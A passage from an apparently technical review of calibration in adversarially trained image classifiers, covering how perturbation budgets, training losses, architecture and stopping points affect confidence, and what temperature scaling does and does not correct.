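| ℓ2, Kireev and colleagues | 0.1 | 3.7% | Overconfident |
| ℓ2, Croce and colleagues | usually 0.5 | 1.4% for the best model | Mostly underconfident |

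In both norms, the best temperature is above one at the small budget and mostly below one at the usual budget, as predicted. If only the budget mattered, the change from overconfidence to underconfidence would occur between 1/255 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, and between 0.1 and 0.5 in ℓ2.

Training length could explain part of the difference, though. Long training can raise confidence, and Kireev and colleagues kept the final checkpoint, whereas many developers of robust models keep an earlier one. Long training may also explain why the adversarially trained network of Chiron and colleagues was overconfident.

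The sweep by Kireev and colleagues could test the prediction more directly. They plotted the rescaled ECE across the budgets, so they must have fitted a temperature T on clean images for each network. They published only the typical range of T for the selected networks. The individual values would show whether T falls steadily as the budget grows and at what budget it drops below one.

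## How the training loss and architecture change the effect

Networks trained at the same perturbation budget can differ widely in confidence. Among the CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench ranks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Croce and colleagues found one robust model that was overconfident and another with an ECE of 70%. Training losses differ in how much they reward or penalize confident predictions. Some architectures also limit the size of the logits, and longer training tends to increase it.

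### Three training losses

Plain PGD training uses only the cross-entropy on the perturbed image x′. Two popular alternatives also use the clean image x. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES to balance clean accuracy against robustness, and Wang and colleagues designed MART to put more weight on images that the network misclassifies. Let p(x) be the vector of predicted probabilities and p_y(x) the probability of the correct class. The losses for one image are:

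- PGD training: −log p_y(x′)
- TRADES: −log p_y(x) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )
- MART: −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ(x) log( pₖ(x)/pₖ(x′) ), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. Sournac and colleagues explain that the attacks also differ, since PGD training searches for the x′ with the highest cross-entropy and TRADES for the one whose probabilities differ most from the clean ones.

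The TRADES loss has two terms. The first is the ordinary classification loss on clean images, which raises clean confidence. The second penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images. If an attack can still change the output a lot, training can reduce this second term by lowering confidence on the clean image.

MART has no cross-entropy term on the clean image, so the clean output affects the loss only through the consistency term. The weight of that term is small when the network is confident in the correct class. At p_y(x) = 0.95 the weight is 0.05λ, and at 0.4 it is 0.6λ. MART should therefore reduce confidence less than TRADES on images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence.

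The two invented images used earlier to explain small logit gaps give a rough idea of the sizes involved. Their correct-class gaps are 2.8 and 1.05, and an attack lowers each by 1.5. Suppose that training can only multiply all the logits by a common factor. With two classes, and with β and λ both set to 6, the total losses are:

| Factor | Mean clean confidence | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
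| 1 | 84% | **1.18** | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| 1/2 | 72% | 1.23 | 1.40 | 2.68 |
| 1/4 | 62% | 1.29 | **1.18** | **2.67** |
| 1/8 | 56% | 1.34 | 1.22 | 2.70 |

The lowest loss in each column is in bold. The PGD training loss is lowest with the original logits. The TRADES loss is lowest when the logits are scaled to about a quarter of their size, which lowers mean confidence from 84% to about 62%. The MART loss is lowest at a factor between 1/4 and 1/2. With β = 1, the TRADES loss would be lowest at roughly the same factor as the PGD loss, so the effect of TRADES on confidence depends heavily on β.

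A real network can also reduce the consistency term by becoming less sensitive to the attack. This doesn't lower confidence on clean inputs, so the actual drop in confidence is probably smaller than in this example.

### Entropy and prediction sets

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, compared the three losses on a ResNet-50. They started with a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for 60 epochs on each of four smaller datasets, with ten PGD steps, a budget of 8/255, and β = 6 for TRADES. On attacked test images, the predictions of the TRADES and MART networks had higher entropy than those of the PGD-trained network, as the example above would suggest.

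Their main measure of uncertainty comes from conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, here 90%. The method uses held-out labelled images to decide how many classes to include, and less certain networks usually need larger sets.

| CIFAR-100 training | Clean accuracy | Set size, clean | Set size, 100-step PGD | Set size, AutoAttack |
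|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 68.9% | 6.2 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
| PGD training with entropy term | 68.4% | 6.2 | 22.1 | 13.3 |
| TRADES | 62.8% | 8.2 | 27.6 | 12.2 |
| TRADES with entropy term | 57.0% | 10.0 | 26.8 | 12.4 |
| MART | 59.7% | not reported | not reported | 15.3 |

A network with higher entropy can still produce smaller prediction sets. TRADES gave higher entropy than PGD training but smaller sets under AutoAttack, although its sets were larger under the 100-step PGD attack. One reason is that set size also depends on how highly the network ranks the correct class when it is not the top prediction. A network can spread its probability widely and still rank the correct class second or third.

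AutoAttack stops perturbing an image once it has found a wrong prediction, while 100-step PGD keeps raising the loss. This may be why sets are smaller under AutoAttack, even though it is the stronger attack by the usual measure, accuracy.

On clean images, TRADES produced prediction sets with about two more classes per set than PGD training did. The larger sets don't establish that TRADES is more underconfident, because its accuracy was also 6 points lower, and less accurate networks generally need larger sets. Liu and colleagues also applied temperature scaling before building the sets, which removes much of any overall underconfidence. The case that TRADES lowers clean confidence more than PGD training therefore rests mainly on the form of the loss and on the entropy measured under attack.

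### Adding an entropy term or softer labels

The rows with an entropy term come from a variant that Liu and colleagues designed to make predictions more certain. It adds the entropy of the attacked prediction, H, to the loss:

loss = −log p_y(x′) + 0.3 · H( p(x′) )

If 70% of the attacked images of a certain kind in a two-class problem belong to class A, cross-entropy alone is lowest when the network gives class A a probability of 70%. With the entropy term added, the loss is lowest at about 76%. The variant therefore trains the network to be slightly overconfident on attacked images, which could offset some of its underconfidence on clean ones.

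Results on clean inputs were mixed. With PGD training, the entropy term reduced the average prediction set from 1.62 to 1.52 classes on CIFAR-10 and from 13.9 to 11.8 on Caltech-256, a dataset of object photographs in 257 classes. It made no difference on CIFAR-100. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, the average set grew from 8.2 to 10.0 classes and accuracy fell by almost 6 points. Temperature scaling would hide a uniform rise in confidence, so we cannot tell from these results whether the term corrected underconfidence.

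Giving more weight to training images whose correct class ranked near the top but not first worked better. On clean CIFAR-100 images, this change to the loss reduced the average prediction set from 6.2 to 5.2 classes, while accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Better ranking of the classes can therefore shrink the sets without a loss that directly targets confidence.

Label smoothing has the opposite effect to the entropy term. In the two-class example, smoothing of 0.1 would lower the best probability from 70% to 68%. In Liu and colleagues' test on Caltech-256 under attack, label smoothing increased the average set size from 43.2 to 46.4 classes.

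Extra training images raise both clean and robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues note. There seems to be no controlled comparison of how the extra images affect confidence on clean inputs. Robust models trained on extra data often also use a different loss or a larger network, so comparing leaderboard entries cannot isolate the effect of the data.

### Margin-maximising losses

Some methods search for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction, instead of the most damaging one within a fixed size limit. Ding and colleagues train on the image with that perturbation added, which moves the decision boundary away from the clean image. Rony and colleagues also use an attack that looks for small successful perturbations. These two methods produced the only overconfident robust models in the RobustBench calibration tests.

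A likely reason is that these losses penalise confident mistakes less. An image on the boundary between two classes has a gap of zero, so its two-class cross-entropy is log 2, or 0.69, however large the logits are elsewhere. In the example above, PGD training pushes the second image past the boundary, to a gap of −0.45. Its loss is then 0.94, and doubling the logits raises it to 1.24. That increase discourages large logits in PGD training, but it largely disappears when the perturbation stops at the boundary. Any clean images in the loss then push confidence up as they do in standard training.

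This explanation has not been tested directly. The evidence for overconfidence is also limited to three models: one ℓ∞ model by Ding and colleagues and one ℓ2 model from each of the two groups.

### A limit on the logits

The model by Pang and colleagues, with an ECE of 70%, has the opposite problem. A network normally computes the logit of class k as w_k · h, where h is the vector of features from the layers before and w_k is the weight vector for that class. Training can make the logits as large as it needs by lengthening either vector. Pang and colleagues use a hypersphere embedding, which rescales both vectors to length one. The logit is then

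z_k = s · cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors and s is a fixed scale. Every logit lies between −s and s, so no gap can exceed 2s. Putting the most favourable case into the softmax formula gives a limit for K classes:

confidence ≤ e^s / ( e^s + (K − 1)e^(−s) ) = 1 / ( 1 + (K − 1)e^(−2s) )

With ten classes and s = 1, the limit is 45%. Even that is out of reach in practice, because the weight vectors of the nine other classes would all have to point in the same direction. If the ten weight vectors are spread out evenly, the cosine between any two is −1/9. The largest possible gap is then 10/9, and the highest possible confidence is

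1 / ( 1 + 9e^(−10/9) ) ≈ 25%

With a scale of s = 1, a model with 87% accuracy, about average for robust CIFAR-10 models, would have an ECE of at least 62%, even if it were as confident as the scale allows on every input. At that accuracy, the reported ECE of 70% implies a mean confidence of about 17%, which fits a scale close to 1, although Croce and colleagues do not give the scale. With s = 15, confidence can exceed 99.99%, so normalisation causes severe underconfidence only when the scale is small.

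Adversarial training is not the main cause here. Grabinski and colleagues found that the same architecture also had unusually low confidence after standard training, as did an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks. Averaging the members' predictions can lower confidence when they disagree. If two members give "cat" a probability of 90% and the third gives it 10%, the average is 63%.

Outliers like these show that a large ECE may come from a design choice in the last layer and have little to do with how well the network separates the classes.

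### Pooling and activation functions

Architecture can also affect confidence less directly. Convolutional networks repeatedly shrink their internal feature maps, and doing this carelessly turns fine detail into false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing. Grabinski and colleagues tested their own method, frequency low cut pooling, which removes the fine detail before shrinking the map.

One study compared three PreActResNet-18 networks: a standard one, an adversarially trained one with a new pooling method, and a robust one by Rebuffi and colleagues with ordinary pooling. The network with the new pooling had high and fairly uniform confidence on correct predictions and lower confidence on wrong ones. The confidence of the Rebuffi network varied much more. However, the two robust networks were trained differently, so pooling may not explain the difference.

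The evidence on activation functions is weaker still. Most of these networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Grabinski and colleagues examined a WideResNet-28-10 by Dai and colleagues that learns the shapes of its activation functions during training. This network remained highly confident in its correct predictions and was much less confident in its wrong ones. Grabinski and colleagues compared it with a standard network and a robust one by Carmon and colleagues, and called this a sparse basis for conclusions.

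They also describe it as the only RobustBench model without ReLU, but Croce and colleagues name two others, by Gowal and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues, that use Swish, a smooth activation function. If the smaller model by Rebuffi and colleagues also uses Swish, the models in the pooling comparison differ in activation function as well. A controlled test would change only the pooling or only the activation function, keep the loss and training data fixed, and measure the gap between accuracy and confidence.

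### When training stops

The same loss can produce different levels of confidence at different points in training. Liu and colleagues report that, after 60 epochs on CIFAR-100, a network classified about 45% of its training images correctly under attack. Minimizing the loss pushes average confidence on these attacked images toward 45%. Clean test accuracy was 69%, so for the network to be calibrated on clean images, its confidence would have to rise by about 24 points when the attack is removed.

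If training continues until the network fits nearly all the attacked training images, the loss is lowest when confidence is close to 100%. Later checkpoints should therefore be more confident, but Seguin and colleagues found that this holds mainly on training images.

Many developers stop training before this stage to avoid robust overfitting. Croce and colleagues report that the best leaderboard entries were variants of PGD training with additions such as early stopping, extra data and weight averaging. Early stopping protects robustness but probably also preserves underconfidence.

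The choice of checkpoint therefore complicates comparisons between losses. If one developer stops a TRADES network early and another trains a PGD network to the end, the difference in confidence may come from either the loss or the stopping point. Recording clean confidence at every epoch would help separate the two effects.

### Training objectives that target confidence

Several recent methods try to improve confidence during training. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, look for perturbations that leave a prediction correct but make the network unsure of it. The perturbation δ minimises

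CE( p(x + δ), y ) + λ · CE( p(x + δ), uniform )

where CE is the cross-entropy and "uniform" gives every class the same probability. The first term keeps the prediction correct, and the second lowers its confidence. With λ = 5 and ten classes, the minimum gives the correct class a probability of 25% and each of the others 8.3%, so the image is still classified correctly but with little confidence.

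Inverse adversarial training then trains the network on these images with their original labels, which makes it more confident about them. Since they are close to clean images, confidence on clean images should rise too. Cheng and colleagues combined the method with PGD training on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and found about the same robustness as with PGD training alone. They measured calibration only on perturbed images, with budgets of at least 0.02 (about 5/255), so the effect on clean images is unknown.

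Sournac and colleagues replace the softmax with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of class probabilities are. The network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class, and the predicted probability is

p_k = α_k / S, where α_k = e_k + 1 and S = Σⱼ αⱼ

With ten classes, 90 units of evidence for one class and none for the others give a confidence of 91/100, or 91%. With only 10 units, the confidence is 11/20, or 55%, so the network has to accumulate evidence for a class before it can assign that class a high confidence.

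The loss is structured like that of TRADES. One part trains the network on clean images and penalises evidence for wrong classes, while another keeps log α similar on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10 and basic augmentation, the method reached 88.2% clean accuracy, against 85.1% for PGD training and 84.5% for TRADES. It also ranked clean predictions by uncertainty better than either, but Sournac and colleagues did not measure whether confidence matched accuracy.

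Part of the improvement comes from another technique in the method, which trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as its inputs. In a test with a different augmentation, clean and attacked accuracy averaged 71.5% with this technique and 68.5% without it, compared with 67.8% for PGD training.

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. CLIP normalises its image and text vectors, much as Pang and colleagues normalise features and weights. But it then divides the cosine similarity between them by a temperature that can be as small as 0.01, so its logits can reach 100 and normalisation does not prevent high confidence.

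Lu and colleagues' loss is the cross-entropy on attacked images plus a term that keeps the Dirichlet distributions for clean and attacked images similar. Unlike a comparison of softmax probabilities, this term also penalises an attack that raises or lowers every logit by the same amount. Average clean accuracy over 16 datasets was 43.8% with cross-entropy alone, 45.0% with a softmax consistency term and 54.2% with the Dirichlet term, compared with 64.5% for the original CLIP. Their method had a lower ECE under AutoAttack than existing fine-tuning methods, but this does not show how well its confidence matches accuracy on clean images.

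## What temperature scaling corrects and what it leaves

Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training, so it works even on a robust model that someone else trained. It needs only some labelled clean images and adds a single number to the model. If the model's logits are too small by a similar factor on every image, temperature scaling removes most of the underconfidence. It doesn't restore lost accuracy, and a temperature that suits clean images may be wrong for corrupted or attacked ones.

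### Choosing the temperature

The procedure has four steps.

1. Set aside labelled clean images that played no part in training and will play none in testing.
2. Run the network on them once and store the logits.
3. For each candidate T, divide the stored logits by T, apply the softmax and compute either the log loss (the cross-entropy) or the ECE. Keep the T with the lowest score.
4. At test time, divide every image's logits by that T before the softmax.

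Suppose a robust ten-class model gives every image one logit of 2 and nine logits of 0, and 87% of its predictions are right.

| T | Confidence | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 41.9% | 1.057 |
| 0.5 | 85.8% | 1.2% | 0.673 |
| 0.488 | 87.0% | 0% | 0.672 |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 12.7% | 1.043 |

Both scores are lowest at T = 0.488, where confidence equals accuracy. At T = 0.25 the model is overconfident, and its log loss is almost as high as it was without rescaling.

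When logits differ between images, log loss and ECE can favour different temperatures. Log loss is lowest at the temperature where the correct class's logit and the probability-weighted mean of all the logits have the same average over the images. In the example, these averages are 0.87 × 2 and p̂ × 2, so they are equal when p̂ = 0.87. With real logits, a wrong prediction with a very large logit gap adds a lot to log loss but little to ECE, so a few confident mistakes can raise the T that minimises log loss.

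When Guo, Tao and colleagues trained a small network on ImageNet to choose a temperature for each image from its logit gap, the log loss fell by 15% between epochs 30 and 80 while the ECE rose by 8%. A single temperature has much less freedom to fit the data, so the conflict between the two scores should usually be smaller.

### Robust models after rescaling

For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues minimised the ECE directly, using 15 bins of equal width. The ECE jumps whenever an image moves from one bin to another, which rules out gradient-based methods, so they tried every T from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001, along with the reciprocal of each value, up to 1,000. No model's best temperature was at the edge of this range.

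Rescaling closed much, but not all, of the calibration gap between the robust models and the standard one. Croce and colleagues concluded that developers should also work on calibration during training. The standard model's ECE after rescaling was 1.11%. They give no average for the rescaled ℓ∞ models in the text.

Small differences between rescaled models mean little. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a measured ECE above zero, because the number of right predictions in each bin varies by chance. With B bins, n images and accuracy a, its ECE averages at most about

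√(2/π) · √( B · a(1 − a) / n )

With 15 bins and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an average ECE of at most 0.7% at the standard model's accuracy of 94.8%, and at most 1.0% at a robust model's accuracy of 87%. Chance could therefore explain why one ℓ2 model had a slightly lower rescaled ECE (1.00%) than the standard model. It could also explain part of the gap that remains for the ℓ∞ models, but on average no more than about one percentage point of it.

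Croce and colleagues do not state which images they used to choose T for RobustBench. Kireev and colleagues, two of whom also worked on RobustBench, describe the same grid search and chose T on the clean test images. If RobustBench did this too, its rescaled ECEs are too low, because T was fitted partly to chance errors in the images used to measure them. The effect should be small, since T is a single number chosen using thousands of images.

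Choosing T on the test images would also make each rescaled ECE the lowest that any temperature on the grid could achieve on those images. The remaining gap could then not come from a poor choice of T, only from chance or from errors that no single temperature can fix.

*Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) describes the usual practice of keeping the two sets of images separate. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, did this with standard networks on CIFAR-10, choosing T by log loss. For a ResNet-50 with 88.6% accuracy, rescaling lowered the ECE on 5,000 separate test images from 3.6% to 2.0%. With so few images, chance alone could produce an ECE of up to about 1.4%.

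The size of the calibration error before temperature scaling poorly predicts how much will remain afterward. In the RobustBench model with an ECE of 70%, most of the error probably comes from the small scale s of its last layer. Dividing the logits by T = 1/15 is equivalent at test time to raising s from 1 to 15, which almost completely removes the limit on confidence. A much smaller ECE can be harder to remove if it comes from errors that vary between images.

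### Errors that one temperature cannot fix

A single temperature corrects clean confidence exactly in the one-feature example, but real networks can have errors that differ between classes, images and confidence levels.

Suppose a robust model labels equally many images "ship" and "cat", all with 60% confidence, and is right about 95% of the ships and 65% of the cats. If the logits follow the same pattern in both groups, the best temperature raises both confidences to 80%. The ECE falls from 20% to zero, but the model is still underconfident about ships by 15 points and is now overconfident about cats by 15. These errors cancel in the ECE because both groups are in the same bin.

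Croce and colleagues found that the accuracy of robust models under attack varied widely between CIFAR-10 classes, and was especially low for "deer" under ℓ∞ attacks. They did not measure calibration for each class, so how much it varies between classes on clean images is unknown.

Differences between images can also rule out a single temperature. Guo, Tao and colleagues worked out which temperatures can give an image a chosen confidence p when its logit gap is m. For K classes and p above one half, the range is

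m / log( (K − 1)p/(1 − p) ) ≤ T ≤ m / log( p/(1 − p) )

The lower end applies when all the other classes are tied, and the upper end when only one of them matters. For ten classes and a confidence of 80%, the ranges are:

| Logit gap | Lowest T | Highest T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 2.89 |

If the model is right 80% of the time on images with a gap of 1 and on images with a gap of 4, no single T can calibrate both groups. Guo, Tao and colleagues saw a related pattern in a vision transformer on ImageNet. Among images with similar confidence, the model tended to be more underconfident about those with larger gaps.

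A single T also determines how much each confidence level moves relative to the others. With two classes, T = 0.5 raises a confidence of 60% to 69% and one of 80% to 94%. Every T leaves 50% unchanged, so temperature scaling can't correct the model's 50% predictions if they are right 60% of the time.

More flexible methods fit a temperature for each class or train a network to choose one for each image. A per-image temperature still leaves the predicted class unchanged because it divides all of that image's logits by the same number. Guo, Tao and colleagues report that their method, which chooses T from the logit gap, works with as few as 50 labelled images. They list tests on standard, long-tailed (some classes have far fewer images than others) and shifted data, but none on adversarially trained models. Such a test could show how much of the error that remains in RobustBench comes from differences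 between images.

The labels are another source of error. CIFAR-10H has labels from about 51 people for each CIFAR-10 test image, and they sometimes disagree. When Dogah chose T to match the spread of these labels, it was 26% to 32% higher than the T chosen from single labels. Part of this difference may arise because Dogah minimised squared error for the human labels and log loss for the single ones. Still, some uncertainty is appropriate for an ambiguous image, and a temperature chosen from single labels may remove too much of it.

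### Predictions and decisions

Rescaling doesn't change any predicted class, so it affects neither accuracy nor robustness. But it can change decisions that depend on the probabilities. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* studies classifiers that choose the class with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one. Suppose a model gives a scan an 80% probability of being benign and a 20% probability of being malignant, and missing a malignant case costs five times as much as a false alarm. Calling the scan benign has an expected cost of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and calling it malignant has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the classifier chooses malignant.

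With T = 0.5, the probabilities become 94.1% and 5.9%. The expected loss is now 0.29 for a benign label and 0.94 for a malignant one, so the model classifies the scan as benign. Rescaling has avoided an unnecessary follow-up if the model was underconfident, but it may have caused a missed case if the rescaled confidence is too high for this scan.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

A calibrated model can still be poor at separating its right predictions from its wrong ones. A model that is right 87% of the time and assigns 87% confidence to every prediction is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which predictions to check.

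With two classes, temperature scaling cannot improve this separation. Confidence then depends only on the logit gap, and dividing every gap by the same number leaves the images in the same order. With more classes, the order can change, as this ten-class example shows:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image A: top logit 2 above nine tied classes | 45% | 86% |
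| Image B: top logit 0.5 above one class, the rest far below | 62% | 73% |

At T = 1 the model is more confident about image B, and at T = 0.5 it is more confident about image A. As T approaches zero, images rank by the gap between their top two logits. At very high T, they rank by how far the top logit is above the mean of all the logits. Either order could be better for finding mistakes, and the usual ways of choosing T don't take this into account.

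Grabinski and colleagues found that robust and standard models have about the same average ROC curves on clean CIFAR images, but the precision-recall curves slightly favour the standard models. On clean ImageNet images, the standard model did best.

Some robust models come closer than others to matching standard ones. A robust PreActResNet-18 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.852 with ordinary pooling and 0.890 with the pooling method of Grabinski and colleagues, compared with 0.896 for the standard network.

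The training loss seems to matter too. Sournac and colleagues measured the same area for WideResNet-34-10 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, ranking predictions by entropy. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. Cutout augments the data by masking part of each training image.

| Training | Clean accuracy, basic augmentation | Area, basic augmentation | Area, Cutout |
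|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.1% | 0.868 | 0.858 |
| PGD training with AWP | 85.3% | 0.851 | 0.830 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 0.799 | 0.814 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 0.810 | 0.799 |

With basic augmentation, PGD training and TRADES gave almost the same accuracy, but PGD training separated right from wrong predictions much better. The separation varied much less across the three training runs than between the two methods, with standard deviations of 0.007 for PGD training and 0.003 for TRADES. Even if both networks were perfectly calibrated, a user who checks uncertain predictions by hand would probably find mistakes more easily with the PGD-trained one. The comparison doesn't include a standard network, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training made the separation worse.

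### Corrupted and attacked images

A temperature below one raises confidence on every image, including corrupted and attacked ones. After calibration on clean images, mean confidence on those images equals clean accuracy. If mean confidence on other images is no higher than on clean ones, it can exceed their accuracy by at most the drop in accuracy. For the PGD-trained network of Sournac and colleagues with basic augmentation, this gives the following limits:

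| Images | Accuracy | Largest possible excess of mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.1% | 0 points |
| Corrupted (CIFAR-10-C) | 76.1% | 9.0 points |
| Attacked (AutoAttack) | 51.6% | 33.5 points |

Corrupted images therefore pose a limited risk for this network, and rescaling could even help if the network was very underconfident about them. Kireev and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network loses 20.5 points of accuracy on corrupted images, so the limit on its risk is more than twice as high.

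Measurements on corrupted images are mixed. In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ECE on these images tended to fall as the ℓ∞ training budget grew, even after rescaling, although the temperature that best calibrated the 8/255 network on clean images was probably below one. But rescaling worsened their Fast PAT network's calibration on corrupted images.

There seems to be no published measurement of how fitting the temperature T on clean images changes a robust image classifier's calibration under attack. In the one-feature example with a budget of 0.5, dividing the logits by T = 2/3 turns the adversarially trained classifier into the standard one. This removes 4 points of underconfidence on clean inputs but makes the classifier 5 points overconfident on attacked ones.

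The effect could be larger in real networks, because Dong and colleagues' networks were already overconfident on attacked images. If such a network is also underconfident on clean images, correcting this with temperature scaling makes it more overconfident on attacked ones.

Confidence may still separate right from wrong predictions under attack, but how well it does so depends on the attack. For PGD-trained networks with basic augmentation, Sournac and colleagues report a higher area under the ROC curve on images attacked with AutoAttack (0.975) than on clean images. Many of the wrong predictions probably have low confidence because AutoAttack stops as soon as the model misclassifies an image. An attack that keeps raising the loss can make the model more confident in its mistakes. On their main measure, where lower is better, PGD-trained networks with Cutout scored 12.2 under AutoAttack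 and 15.5 under 100-step PGD.

Rescaling also changes which images fall below a fixed confidence cut-off. If a system sends every image with confidence below 0.8 to a person, an image with confidence 0.45 at T = 1 gets checked. At T = 0.5 its confidence may rise to 0.86, and nobody checks it. An attacked image with the same logits would also go unchecked, so users should choose the cut-off again after rescaling and test it on the kinds of images they expect.

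### Effects on measured robustness

Rescaling doesn't change which perturbed images fool a model, but it can change whether an attack finds them. Attacks that use the cross-entropy follow the gradient

∇ₓL = (1/T) · Σₖ pₖ(T) · (∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓz_y)

where y is the correct class. The factor 1/T has no effect on ℓ∞ PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign. But T also changes the probabilities pₖ, which determine how much each wrong class contributes. A low T concentrates the attack on the strongest rival, while a high T spreads it over all the wrong classes. A very low T can remove the gradient altogether, much as very large logits probably did in the networks of Xuan and colleagues.

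*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated a similar problem with text classifiers. Changing the temperature to make a film-review classifier extremely confident raised its accuracy under one attack from 17.8% to 54.4%, while its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 89.0%. Most of the apparent gain disappeared when the attacker recalibrated the model before attacking. The temperatures that correct robust image classifiers are usually much less extreme, so the effect should be smaller.

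Robustness tests can avoid the problem with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. One of the attacks in AutoAttack uses the difference of logits ratio:

loss = −( z_y − max over k ≠ y of zₖ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Dividing every logit by T divides both the numerator and the denominator by T, so the loss stays the same.
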